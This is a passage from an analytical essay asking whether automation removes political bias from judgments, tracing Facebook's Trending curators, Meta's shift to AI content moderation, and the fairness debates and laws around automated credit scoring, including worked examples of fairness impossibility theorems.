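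The accusations therefore concerned both the curators' own politics and the rules they followed. Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), answered them in *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, a letter to the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Stretch reported that curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". The company's inquiry found no systematic bias, though it could not exclude isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

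Identical approval rates make widespread favouritism by the curators less likely, even though Facebook was investigating itself. But they are only one standard of fairness. If the algorithm had offered more hoaxes from one side than the other, careful curators would have approved the two sides' topics at different rates.

The rules were harder to defend. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Facebook acknowledged that its guidance before July 2015 may have kept out some popular topics because major news organisations had not covered them. Under that guidance, even a curator with no political preference would have excluded a story that only small conservative sites had reported. In May 2016, Facebook stopped using lists of outlets to find topics, confirm them or rate their importance. This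 dealt with much of the complaint about the rules three months before Facebook dismissed anyone.

In *Search FYI*, its announcement of 26 August, Facebook gave scale as its main reason for automating. It wanted to cover more topics in more countries, which would be hard if people had to summarise each topic by hand. It said it was acting sooner than planned because of feedback earlier that year, and that the change would let its team "make fewer individual decisions about topics". This was a modest version of the claim that automation removes the politics from a judgment, because people would still weed out topics such as #lunch, which is popular every day and isn't news.

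Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported that Facebook had dismissed all 15 to 18 curators and that engineers would now check the algorithm's choices. Two days later, Trending promoted an invented story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Shahani, in *Facebook Faces Trending News Problems After Firing Curators*, said that Facebook had hoped to solve its problem by relying more on algorithms and less on people, but had created a new one.

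However, a person had approved the Kelly story. Slate (2016) found that the algorithm was apparently the one Facebook had used all along, and that the new review team had accepted the topic because enough articles and posts mentioned it. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* reports that curators had to verify a topic independently, for example by checking other news sources. Their replacements had to accept any topic with at least three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts.

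Under the new rule, reviewers did not consider who had published a story, so they had less room to favour the left. The rule also let in any hoax that three websites repeated. Facebook had in effect decided that leaving out a popular story was a worse error than promoting a false one.

The Post logged the topics shown to four accounts on workdays from 31 August to 22 September and found five fake stories and three profoundly inaccurate ones. The stories had no consistent political slant. One was a satirical article about an American football team, and another claimed that the 11 September 2001 attacks were a controlled demolition. Nobody had run the same test on the curators, so the audit can't show how much worse Trending had become. But one former curator told Slate that only about 20 of every 50 topics from the algorithm matched real news events, which suggests that the curators had been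 rejecting many that didn't.

Some critics immediately argued that automation had moved the politics rather than removed it. Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem*, argued that Facebook's programmers were now its editors. He recalled that in 2014, after the shooting of a Black man in Ferguson, Missouri, Trending showed most users nothing about it and offered them posts about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was because few people were sharing posts about Ferguson, or because Facebook's main feed, which another algorithm controls, had shown them too few such posts to share.

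Quartz suspected that the algorithm had learned the curators' biases, because their main purpose seemed to have been to train it. The evidence for this is thin. A curator who had done the job for almost a year told Slate that the algorithm's suggestions had not noticeably changed.

Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) announced that everyone in a region would see the same topics instead of personalised lists. By May, according to Facebook's *Update on Trending* (2017), the software was choosing the main article on each topic partly by how much users engaged with it, how much they engaged with its publisher overall and whether other articles linked to it. Counting engagement with the publisher favours outlets that already have a large audience, as the old lists of outlets probably did. But users now determined which outlets benefited, while Facebook's staff had decided only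 that popularity should count.

Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, explained that the feature produced less than 1.5 percent of clicks to news publishers and that people found it less and less useful. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) doubted that these were the only reasons, given the controversy.

Once Facebook dismissed the curators, nobody could accuse them of burying current stories, but people complained about hoaxes and junk instead. The Next Web's *Facebook has killed the hated Trending Topics bar* (2018) notes that both political sides accused Trending of bias during its four years, but not how many did so after August 2016. Facebook had also changed the staff, the rule and the display at the same time. The hoaxes are therefore stronger evidence against the new rule than against automation, since a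 stricter rule might have kept them out with the same algorithm.

### Moving the moderators to Texas

In January 2025, Meta again responded to accusations of bias by changing who made the decisions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the partnerships in which outside organisations checked viral claims in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Notes written by volunteers would replace the fact-checks. He also announced that moderation staff would move from California to Texas. He said this should build trust because there is "less concern about the bias of our teams" in Texas, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

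Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) objected that Meta had always had moderators in Texas and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies. The other changes he announced support this point. Users could now allege that gay or transgender people were mentally ill, so a moderator who followed the rules would have removed such a post one week and left it up the next, wherever they worked. Zuckerberg also told his staff to aim the company's existing automated filters at severe violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and to act on lesser ones only when a user reported them.

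President-elect Trump called the changes "excellent". FIRE, a free-speech group, supported them and pointed to Meta's argument that biased decisions had eroded users' trust. Current and former employees told Platformer that harmful speech would increase. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, some of which censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped the looser rules would apply evenly and not only to "hot-button U.S. political topics".

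### Why Meta replaced reviewers with AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors and describes the new tools as built on large language models. By June, the models were handling half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to have them handle nine out of ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

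Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, citing Axios, also put AI's share at half. His headline is about staff, but the *Financial Times* figure is about tasks. Meta could automate 90 percent of the tasks and still need more than a tenth of the reviewers, because the remaining cases would probably take longer.

Meta's reasons differed from Facebook's in 2016.

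| Reason | Trending, 2016 | AI review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fewer individual decisions by staff, after accusations against them | Safeguards against bias in the AI, but no complaint about biased reviewers |
| Scale | More topics and more countries | More languages, and extra capacity when needed |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Savings of billions to help pay for AI investment, according to insiders; Meta denies this was the motive |
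| Reviewers' welfare | Not mentioned | Less repetitive viewing of graphic content |

A company that automates to save money can succeed even if every accusation of bias continues, and it has little reason to find out whether automation has removed the politics. Meta did not claim that it had removed them. It wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps apply it more consistently, and that its Community Standards, the rules for what people may post, would stay the same. The change to Trending is the better test of whether automation removes politics, because Facebook at least connected that change to the charge of bias.

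### From a written policy to a removed post

Older moderation software usually gives each post a statistical score learned from posts that reviewers have labelled, so reviewers may have to label new examples if a rule changes. A language model can read the rule itself, along with the post and any context that seems relevant, such as the comment the post replies to. Other software then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person, depending on the model's verdict.

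In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a right-wing conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, when it appears with "content-level threat signals" (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). This rule leaves much to decide, for example when someone posts a picture of an Antifa flag above the words "see you at their rally on Saturday".

The people who wrote the policy have already decided which movements to name. If they name one from each side, a reader who thinks one movement is far more dangerous than the other could call that false balance. The model then has to classify a post as a threat or an invitation to a peaceful protest. When its confidence is low, the outcome depends on the threshold, which reflects whether the company fears violence or censorship more.

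How the model classifies a post's words depends partly on earlier reviewers. According to heise online, Meta's models learned in part from human decisions on appeals. If those reviewers tended to treat ambiguous posts from one side as jokes and from the other as threats, a model could copy that pattern. Appeals are also an unusual sample, because some users know how to contest a decision and others give up.

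A company can set a threshold in words, too. A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute criticises the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta created to rule on difficult cases, for objecting to a post about migration to Germany. The commentator thinks the Board chose the most hostile reading possible, and that the post's author may have been criticising asylum policy on the basis of crime statistics. Meta presumed that an unclear post did not break its rules, and the Board recommended reversing that presumption. Such a reversal means retraining thousands of human reviewers, but an engineer might make the same change to a language model by editing one sentence of its instructions. The model would then apply the change to posts about migration in every country.

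Deciding which appeals deserve a person's time is another value choice. Meta says that people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to the police. For other mistakes, it promises better ways to appeal, with help from an AI assistant. That ranking makes sense if losing an account is the worst thing that can happen to a user, but a campaigner might think it worse to lose a single post the day before an election.

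### What the error rates leave out

In Meta's own tests, language models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers on average and found 10 percent more violations, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by heise online. Meta announced in March that one system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The other tests in the announcement covered scams, fake celebrity accounts and hijacked accounts.

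People of every party want fewer scams, so we can learn little from these results about contested posts. On a post about migration, an "error" is a decision that differs from the one Meta's labellers judged correct.

Changes in how reviewers label posts can also change the statistics, even when the content stays the same. Meta estimates how common rule-breaking content is by having people label samples of posts. In late 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labelled the samples. This happened even though nudity and sexual activity are much easier to define than hate speech. Meta now plans to use AI for such measurements as well. If the same model both enforced a rule and measured compliance with it,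 a misreading of the rule would not show up in the figures.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produce hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1 percent of 100 billion is 100 million. The figure is a share of everything people posted, not of everything Meta removed. If Meta removed 1 percent of all posts and got a tenth of those removals wrong, it would report an error rate of 0.1 percent. Meta says the rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

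Neither a single global rate nor a count of removals can show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped set up Meta's fact-checking partnerships, told Platformer that Zuckerberg had ignored research showing that if one side shares more misinformation, even-handed enforcement will sanction that side more often.

Suppose two political groups each publish 1,000 posts, of which 100 from the first group and 50 from the second break a rule. A system catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly removes 1 percent of the other posts, whichever group wrote them. It will remove 89 posts from the first group and about 50 from the second. The first group will see bias, although the system is equally accurate for both. To find unequal errors, a tester would have to compare the share of each group's innocent posts that the system removed and the share of each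 group's violations that it missed. The tester would also need both groups to agree on which posts broke the rule, and they may disagree about what counts as misinformation.

Meta doesn't appear to have published such a comparison for its new models, by political leaning or by language. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Wider coverage should help users whose languages Meta used to neglect, but a model can still make more mistakes in those languages than in English.

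The public evidence of uneven treatment consists mostly of incidents from before the change. Platformer reported that Meta had for months blocked teenagers from searching for LGBTQ content, apparently by accident. A Meta spokesman pointed out that the left had complained about the removal of posts supporting Palestine, just as the right had complained about the removal of its own. Such cases show that errors can hit a particular group hard, but both sides can supply examples, and listing them can't settle who suffers more.

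### Complaints since the change

Most of the criticism of the AI reviewers in these sources concerns safety and haste, not partisan bias. According to heise online, some Meta staff think the company is moving too fast and has too few ways to measure performance, and they say the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* links the automation to Meta's decision in May 2026 to cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the teams that handle abuse and disinformation. APC, a network of civil society groups, fears that the cost-cutting will harm people in poorer and politically unstable countries. It blames the company's priorities, which a more accurate model would not change.

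By then, conservatives had less reason to object, because Meta had changed its rules in 2025 to be closer to their views. If Meta had automated moderation under the old rules, a model would have removed the posts they wanted to protect, perhaps more consistently than the moderators in California did.

Before either change, the Oversight Board (2024) warned that algorithms can "lean to one side of ideological divides". Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports that Meta did not consult the Board about the 2025 changes. The Board's leaders responded warmly to Meta's March 2026 plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought that AI could bring significant benefits if it lived up to Meta's goals, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users.

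By October, the Oversight Board had started its own study. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) adds that AI could spare reviewers some psychological harm, but lists bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the risks. It repeats the Board's call for independent oversight and for data that would let outsiders judge performance. The Board is better placed than other critics because it has had early access to Meta's system, but that access is confidential and Meta funded the Board's creation. The Board is now asking the public how companies should test and audit such systems, about six months after Meta began to deploy them.

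## Did credit scoring take the politics out of lending?

American lenders tested automated judgments for bias long before social platforms did. They have used statistical scores for more than half a century, most of it under laws against discrimination. Scores made it harder for a loan officer to refuse people for being Black or female, and later automation seems to have reduced such discrimination further. The argument has since turned to which facts a score may use, and what result would be fair when two groups have different repayment records.

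### From intuition to a number

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), credit managers before the 1970s routinely used "judgment" or "intuition" to decide who got credit. Many assumed that women managed money badly or would stop earning once they had children. A woman typically needed a man to co-sign, even if she earned more than he did.

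Lenders began to use statistical scoring in the middle of the twentieth century, partly to remove prejudice from their decisions. But many still scored applicants on facts that reflected the old prejudices. A scorecard that deducts the same number of points from all single women is consistent, but it still discriminates against them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. Congress soon added race, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, with some exceptions for age. Congress applied the ban to scorecards as well as to managers, even where one of these facts would have helped to predict default.

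Early scorecards usually belonged to a single lender. In 1989, Fair Isaac, which built scorecards, introduced a general score, calculated from a person's credit bureau file, that any lender could buy. In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, recommended Fair Isaac's FICO score for the loans they bought.

Much of the power to define a good borrower thus passed from thousands of lenders to one company and the bureaus that supplied its data. Any gap in those data now affected applicants everywhere. Payday lenders, for example, seldom tell the bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid payday loans often end up in the files. A customer can therefore lose points for defaulting without being able to gain any for repaying. Fair-lending law, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fair Lending Model*, covers institutions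 that lend to consumers but not vendors of credit scores, so the company has fewer duties than the lenders that use its score.

### How much discrimination automation removed

In 2018 and 2019, American lenders refused about 18 percent of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, asked how much of this gap came from lenders treating similar people differently. They compared applicants with the same credit scores, debts and down payments, and with the same recommendation from the automated systems that government mortgage programmes use. Those systems do not consider race. A gap of about two percentage points remained. A similarly detailed study had found a gap of about eight points in the early 1990s.

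Even the two-point gap may overstate unequal treatment, because lenders could see some risks that the researchers could not. But automation doesn't explain all of the improvement, since lenders also became more compliant with fair-lending law. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that the unexplained gap was smaller at fintech lenders, which deal with borrowers online.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied interest rates on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies bear the loss if a borrower defaults, and they charge the lender a fee from a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell of that table present the lender with the same default risk, so default risk cannot explain why one pays a higher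 rate than the other.

Black and Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers of equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that the extra charges cost these borrowers over $450 million a year in total. On mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps at fintech lenders were similar to those at other lenders. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintech gaps were smaller on those issued from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. In a 2019 working paper, the same team had reported that fintech lenders discriminated 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders, a stronger claim than the published results support.

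In their own data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps that were small for each borrower, worth a dollar or two a month on a $200,000 mortgage.

A gap in loan prices can persist even if no loan officer is prejudiced. If people in some neighbourhoods have few lenders to choose from, software that looks for the highest rate a customer will accept will charge them more. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note that American courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for unequal prices. They expect the same principle to apply to algorithms, though nobody has yet tested it in court.

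The best evidence that automation reduces discrimination comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the pandemic. The federal government fully guaranteed the loans, so lenders could not lose money on them, and set the size of each loan as a percentage of payroll. Private lenders received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) follows small banks that handed the processing to a software company partway through the programme. Before the change, 4.4 percent of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by six percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate, and by 4.3 points after the researchers controlled for loan size and the firm's type and location.

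Howell and colleagues also used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders more or less at random. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to fund Black-owned firms than other firms, while fintech lenders showed no gap. Automation made more difference in places with more racial hostility, as one would expect if it took decisions away from prejudiced people. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a firm that processes financial documents for lenders, but the pattern appears in several independent datasets.

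These loans resembled the Dutch speeding fines. The government had set the terms, and the software mostly checked paperwork. Nobody had to predict who would repay, whereas a lender making an ordinary loan must.

Some newer software can also bring back the old kind of discrimination. Researchers at Lehigh University gave leading language models loan applications that differed only in the applicant's race, according to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024). The models recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. The researchers thought there might be a simple way to reduce the bias, and developers have since replaced those models. Still, a lender that switched from a race-blind score to a language model would have to check for a bias that the score did not have.

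### When an accurate score treats two groups differently

Suppose a score divides applicants into two levels. In both Group A and Group B, high scorers repay 90 percent of the time and low scorers 50 percent. Group A has 80 high scorers and 20 low scorers, while Group B has 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers. The lender approves only the high scorers.

The lender can defend this policy because a given score means the same thing in both groups, and 90 percent of the approved borrowers in each group repay. But the lender approves 80 percent of group A and only 40 percent of group B.

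Part of that difference reflects repayment, since 82 people in A would repay a loan and only 66 in B would. A critic might therefore compare only the people who would repay. In A, 72 of those 82 people score high enough to get a loan (88 percent), compared with 36 of the 66 in B (55 percent).

The lender would have to approve 22 more of B's reliable borrowers to raise their approval rate from 55 percent to 88 percent. All 22 have low scores, and the lender can't use the score to tell them from the low scorers who will default. It would therefore have to approve about 44 low scorers, of whom about 22 would default.

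| Group and policy | Applicants approved | Reliable borrowers approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high scorers only | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| B, high scorers only | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| B, same share of reliable borrowers as A | 84% | 88% | 69% |
| B, same approval rate as A | 80% | 85% | 70% |

Twenty-two reliable people would gain a loan. Another 22 would have a debt they couldn't pay and a damaged credit record, and the lender or its other customers would bear the losses. Low scorers in B would also have a good chance of a loan, while low scorers in A would have none. Whether the gain is worth these consequences is a value choice.

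In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that better statistics generally cannot remove this conflict. They considered three conditions that a fair score might meet. The first is calibration, which means that among people given a 70 percent chance of repaying, 70 percent repay in each group. The second is that people who will repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will default do too. The score in the example meets only the first condition. People who will repay average 0.85 in A and 0.72 in B, and people who will default average 0.68 in A and 0.55 in B.

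A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, *x* the average score of those who repay and *y* the average score of those who default. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups repay at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal.

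Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a related conflict in yes-or-no decisions. In lending terms, let *V* be the share of approved borrowers who repay, *T* the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan and *F* the share of future defaulters who get one. Then

*F* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*)/*V*] × *T*.

If *V* and *T* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, *F* must differ. The lender in the example could equalise *T* at about 55 percent by refusing 30 of A's high scorers. *V* would stay at 90 percent in both groups, but the lender would approve 28 percent of A's defaulters and 12 percent of B's. It would also turn away 27 people in A who would have repaid, without helping anyone in B.

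Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so no version of the score could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

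Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. The old credit managers faced the same conflict between kinds of fairness, but nobody asked them to state which kind they were giving up.

The theorem doesn't show that all definitions of fairness are equally good, or that the conflict between them is always expensive. Using real FICO scores, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calculated that approving the same share of reliable borrowers in each racial group would cost a lender less than a quarter as much as equalising approval rates. The two policies cost about the same in the example above because the score has only two levels, so the lender has to pick low scorers at random. With a finer score, the lender could approve the people just below the cut-off. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), which also used FICO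 data, found that 91 percent of approved white borrowers and 79 percent of approved Black borrowers repaid under the most accurate rule. Equalising both these repayment rates and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid reduced accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8 percent.

### A blind model and its errors

American law forbids lenders to use different cut-offs for Black and white applicants, even to make the results more equal. It also forbids them to use race or sex in the model, which can make predictions less accurate for some groups.

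Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans that a fintech platform made in 2019 without human involvement. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. By this test, the platform was charging Black borrowers and men too little for their risk and women too much.

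The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built one from the same variables. Their model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and gender would have corrected both errors, but a lender can't legally do that. The platform had to estimate its customers' race and gender from their names and neighbourhoods, so the exact size of these errors is uncertain.

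The same correction would have made loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers. Someone who welcomes the first change and opposes the second can't defend that position on accuracy alone. They could argue that Black borrowers' higher default rates partly reflect past discrimination and that lenders shouldn't charge them for it. Someone else might reply that the platform's other customers didn't cause that history either. Congress prohibited lenders from using race or sex even when doing so would make their predictions more accurate, and the ban applies whether it helps or hurts a particular group.

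### Whose credit was it?

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a couple's property as shared. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference in his marriage. Customers blamed a sexist algorithm, and a customer service agent couldn't explain the entrepreneur's result. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

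The New York State Department of Financial Services then analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics received similar results, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Goldman could also give lawful reasons for its decision on every customer who complained to the Department. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

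The couples and the bank disagreed about whom a lender should judge. The couples saw their finances as belonging to the household, while the bank assessed two individuals. The 1974 law had been a victory for individual assessment, because it let a married woman get credit without her husband. Apple and Goldman had made individual assessment harsher for couples by not letting cardholders add a spouse as an authorised user, so each spouse had to apply alone.

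The Department's statistical test also could not detect a disadvantage that was already in the credit records. If a couple had put the mortgage in the husband's name, he gained a history of payments and his wife did not. The test compared her with men who had equally little credit history. The Department accepted that lawful scoring can carry past discrimination forward and called for stronger laws.

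It did criticize how the bank had treated its customers. Federal law requires lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, and Goldman had made new cardholders wait six months to ask for more credit. The bank dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints. The customers had been wrong about sex discrimination as the law defines it, but because they complained, they could challenge the software's decision sooner.

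### A model that copied its underwriters

In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student-loan company that had combined scores with human discretion. Earnest paid $2.5 million and denied breaking the law. The Attorney General's Office set out the state's allegations in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on approval and price, although the written policy required senior approval for exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors but no rule for balancing them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

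The scoring model also reflected people's guesses, because staff had chosen its variables and weights. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When Earnest began offering a new type of student loan, it designed that loan's model at least partly to reproduce the company's earlier decisions. It may therefore have automated its underwriters' discretion, including any biases they had.

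A college's default rate may well help predict whether a graduate will repay, but the graduate could object that a lender should judge her by her own debts, not her classmates'. The state could act without resolving that argument because it alleged that Earnest had not tested how the variable affected different groups and had not set firm procedures for checking that its variables predicted repayment.

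Under another written rule, which needed no machine learning, Earnest rejected anyone without at least a green card before considering whether they could repay. It used this rule until June 2023. The state also said that Earnest's explanations to rejected applicants were unreliable. Employees picked reasons from a menu that at times left out the educational variables, and sometimes they had to explain a rejection without knowing the reason for the model's decision.

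The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models every year, keep records of how each one works and set up a team to oversee them. It therefore leaves the company's own staff to do much of the daily work of deciding whether a model is fair.

### Who sets the standard now

Earnest's underwriters show that individual discretion is still part of lending and still draws complaints. But most of the disputes since 2019 have been about definitions, such as whether to judge a spouse separately or whether an unintended unequal effect counts as discrimination. Several institutions now share the power to settle these disputes, and they disagree about the answers.

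Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders handle discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at an institution under fair-lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Some institutions sort possible variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are banned from models, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to creditworthiness. Models that set prices or approve loans usually get the closest scrutiny. Otherwise, lenders' methods vary widely. The main pressure on lenders has come from federal examiners, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint.

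Disparate-impact rules never required lenders to approve every group at the same rate. The lender in the worked example could defend its policy by showing that the score measured creditworthiness, but it then had to consider whether another model would serve its purpose about as well with a smaller gap. Neither regulators nor courts defined "about as well." *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a study of consumer-protection law, reports that some lenders consider a fairer model if it performs within one or two percentage points of the existing one, while others do so if the difference is within the margin of statistical error. A compliance officer who chooses between these informal standards is deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller racial gap.

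The federal government has since moved to drop the requirement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as they legally could. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a rule saying that the Act does not cover disparate impact. It was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation had excluded disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG (2026), it argued that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex does not refer to an action's effects.

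The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026. A credit-card model whose data, code and decisions were the same in June and August would have been open to a federal disparate-impact complaint in June but not, on the Bureau's reading, in August. This is strong evidence that the contested judgment lies partly in the legal definition, and that whoever controls the Bureau can change that definition.

Courts can reject the Bureau's interpretation, however. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's new reading. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court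 held in 2015 to cover disparate impact. States can apply their own laws too. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (2025) describes the Earnest case as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. A national lender may therefore have to meet a standard in Massachusetts that the federal regulator has rejected.

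Conservatives have separately accused banks of "debanking", or closing accounts and refusing customers for political reasons. Trump's order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, told regulators to look for past cases and to stop policing the risk that a customer might harm a bank's reputation. It called for banks to base decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk. In December 2025, the regulator of national banks said that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries such as coal and firearms or subjected them to extra review.

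An objective measure of risk is a good remedy against a manager who closes a gun shop's account out of dislike, but it is less useful when software produces a political pattern that nobody intended. A fraud model might close the accounts of one party's donors more often because they favour a payment service that fraudsters also use. The debanking order prohibits restrictions "on the basis of" political beliefs. If regulators read those words as the CFPB reads them in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the donors would have no case. If regulators counted the unequal effect, they would give political groups a protection that the CFPB now denies to racial groups. The Act protects religion but not political opinion.

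European law puts more emphasis on how lenders reach a decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling extended legal duties to the scoring company, which American fair-lending law doesn't cover. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that score individuals' credit as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for bias. Under strict conditions, developers can use sensitive facts such as race to do this. The Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so developers still have to choose among conflicting measures. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

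A separate consumer-credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using information about political opinions, religion or ethnic origin to assess a borrower. It also gives people assessed by software the right to receive an explanation, give their side and have a person review the decision. An applicant like the woman with no mortgage in her name could tell a reviewer that she had helped to pay one for years. The reviewer would have some of the discretion that credit managers lost when lenders adopted scoring, and lenders would need to check whether reviewers used it evenly.

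## Who is accused when a model makes the judgment?

Customers who disliked their Apple Card limits blamed a sexist algorithm, and New York's regulator then investigated the bank that used it. Critics of a chatbot have more targets: its owner, its developer, whoever wrote its instructions, the organisation that deployed it, and the people whose writing it learned from or searched. In the best-known American cases of 2025 and 2026, politicians and users mostly accused owners and developers, some of whom in turn blamed an employee, users or the internet. In experiments, however, people seem to be less angry about a biased decision if an algorithm made it than if a person did.

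### Grok's instructions in 2025

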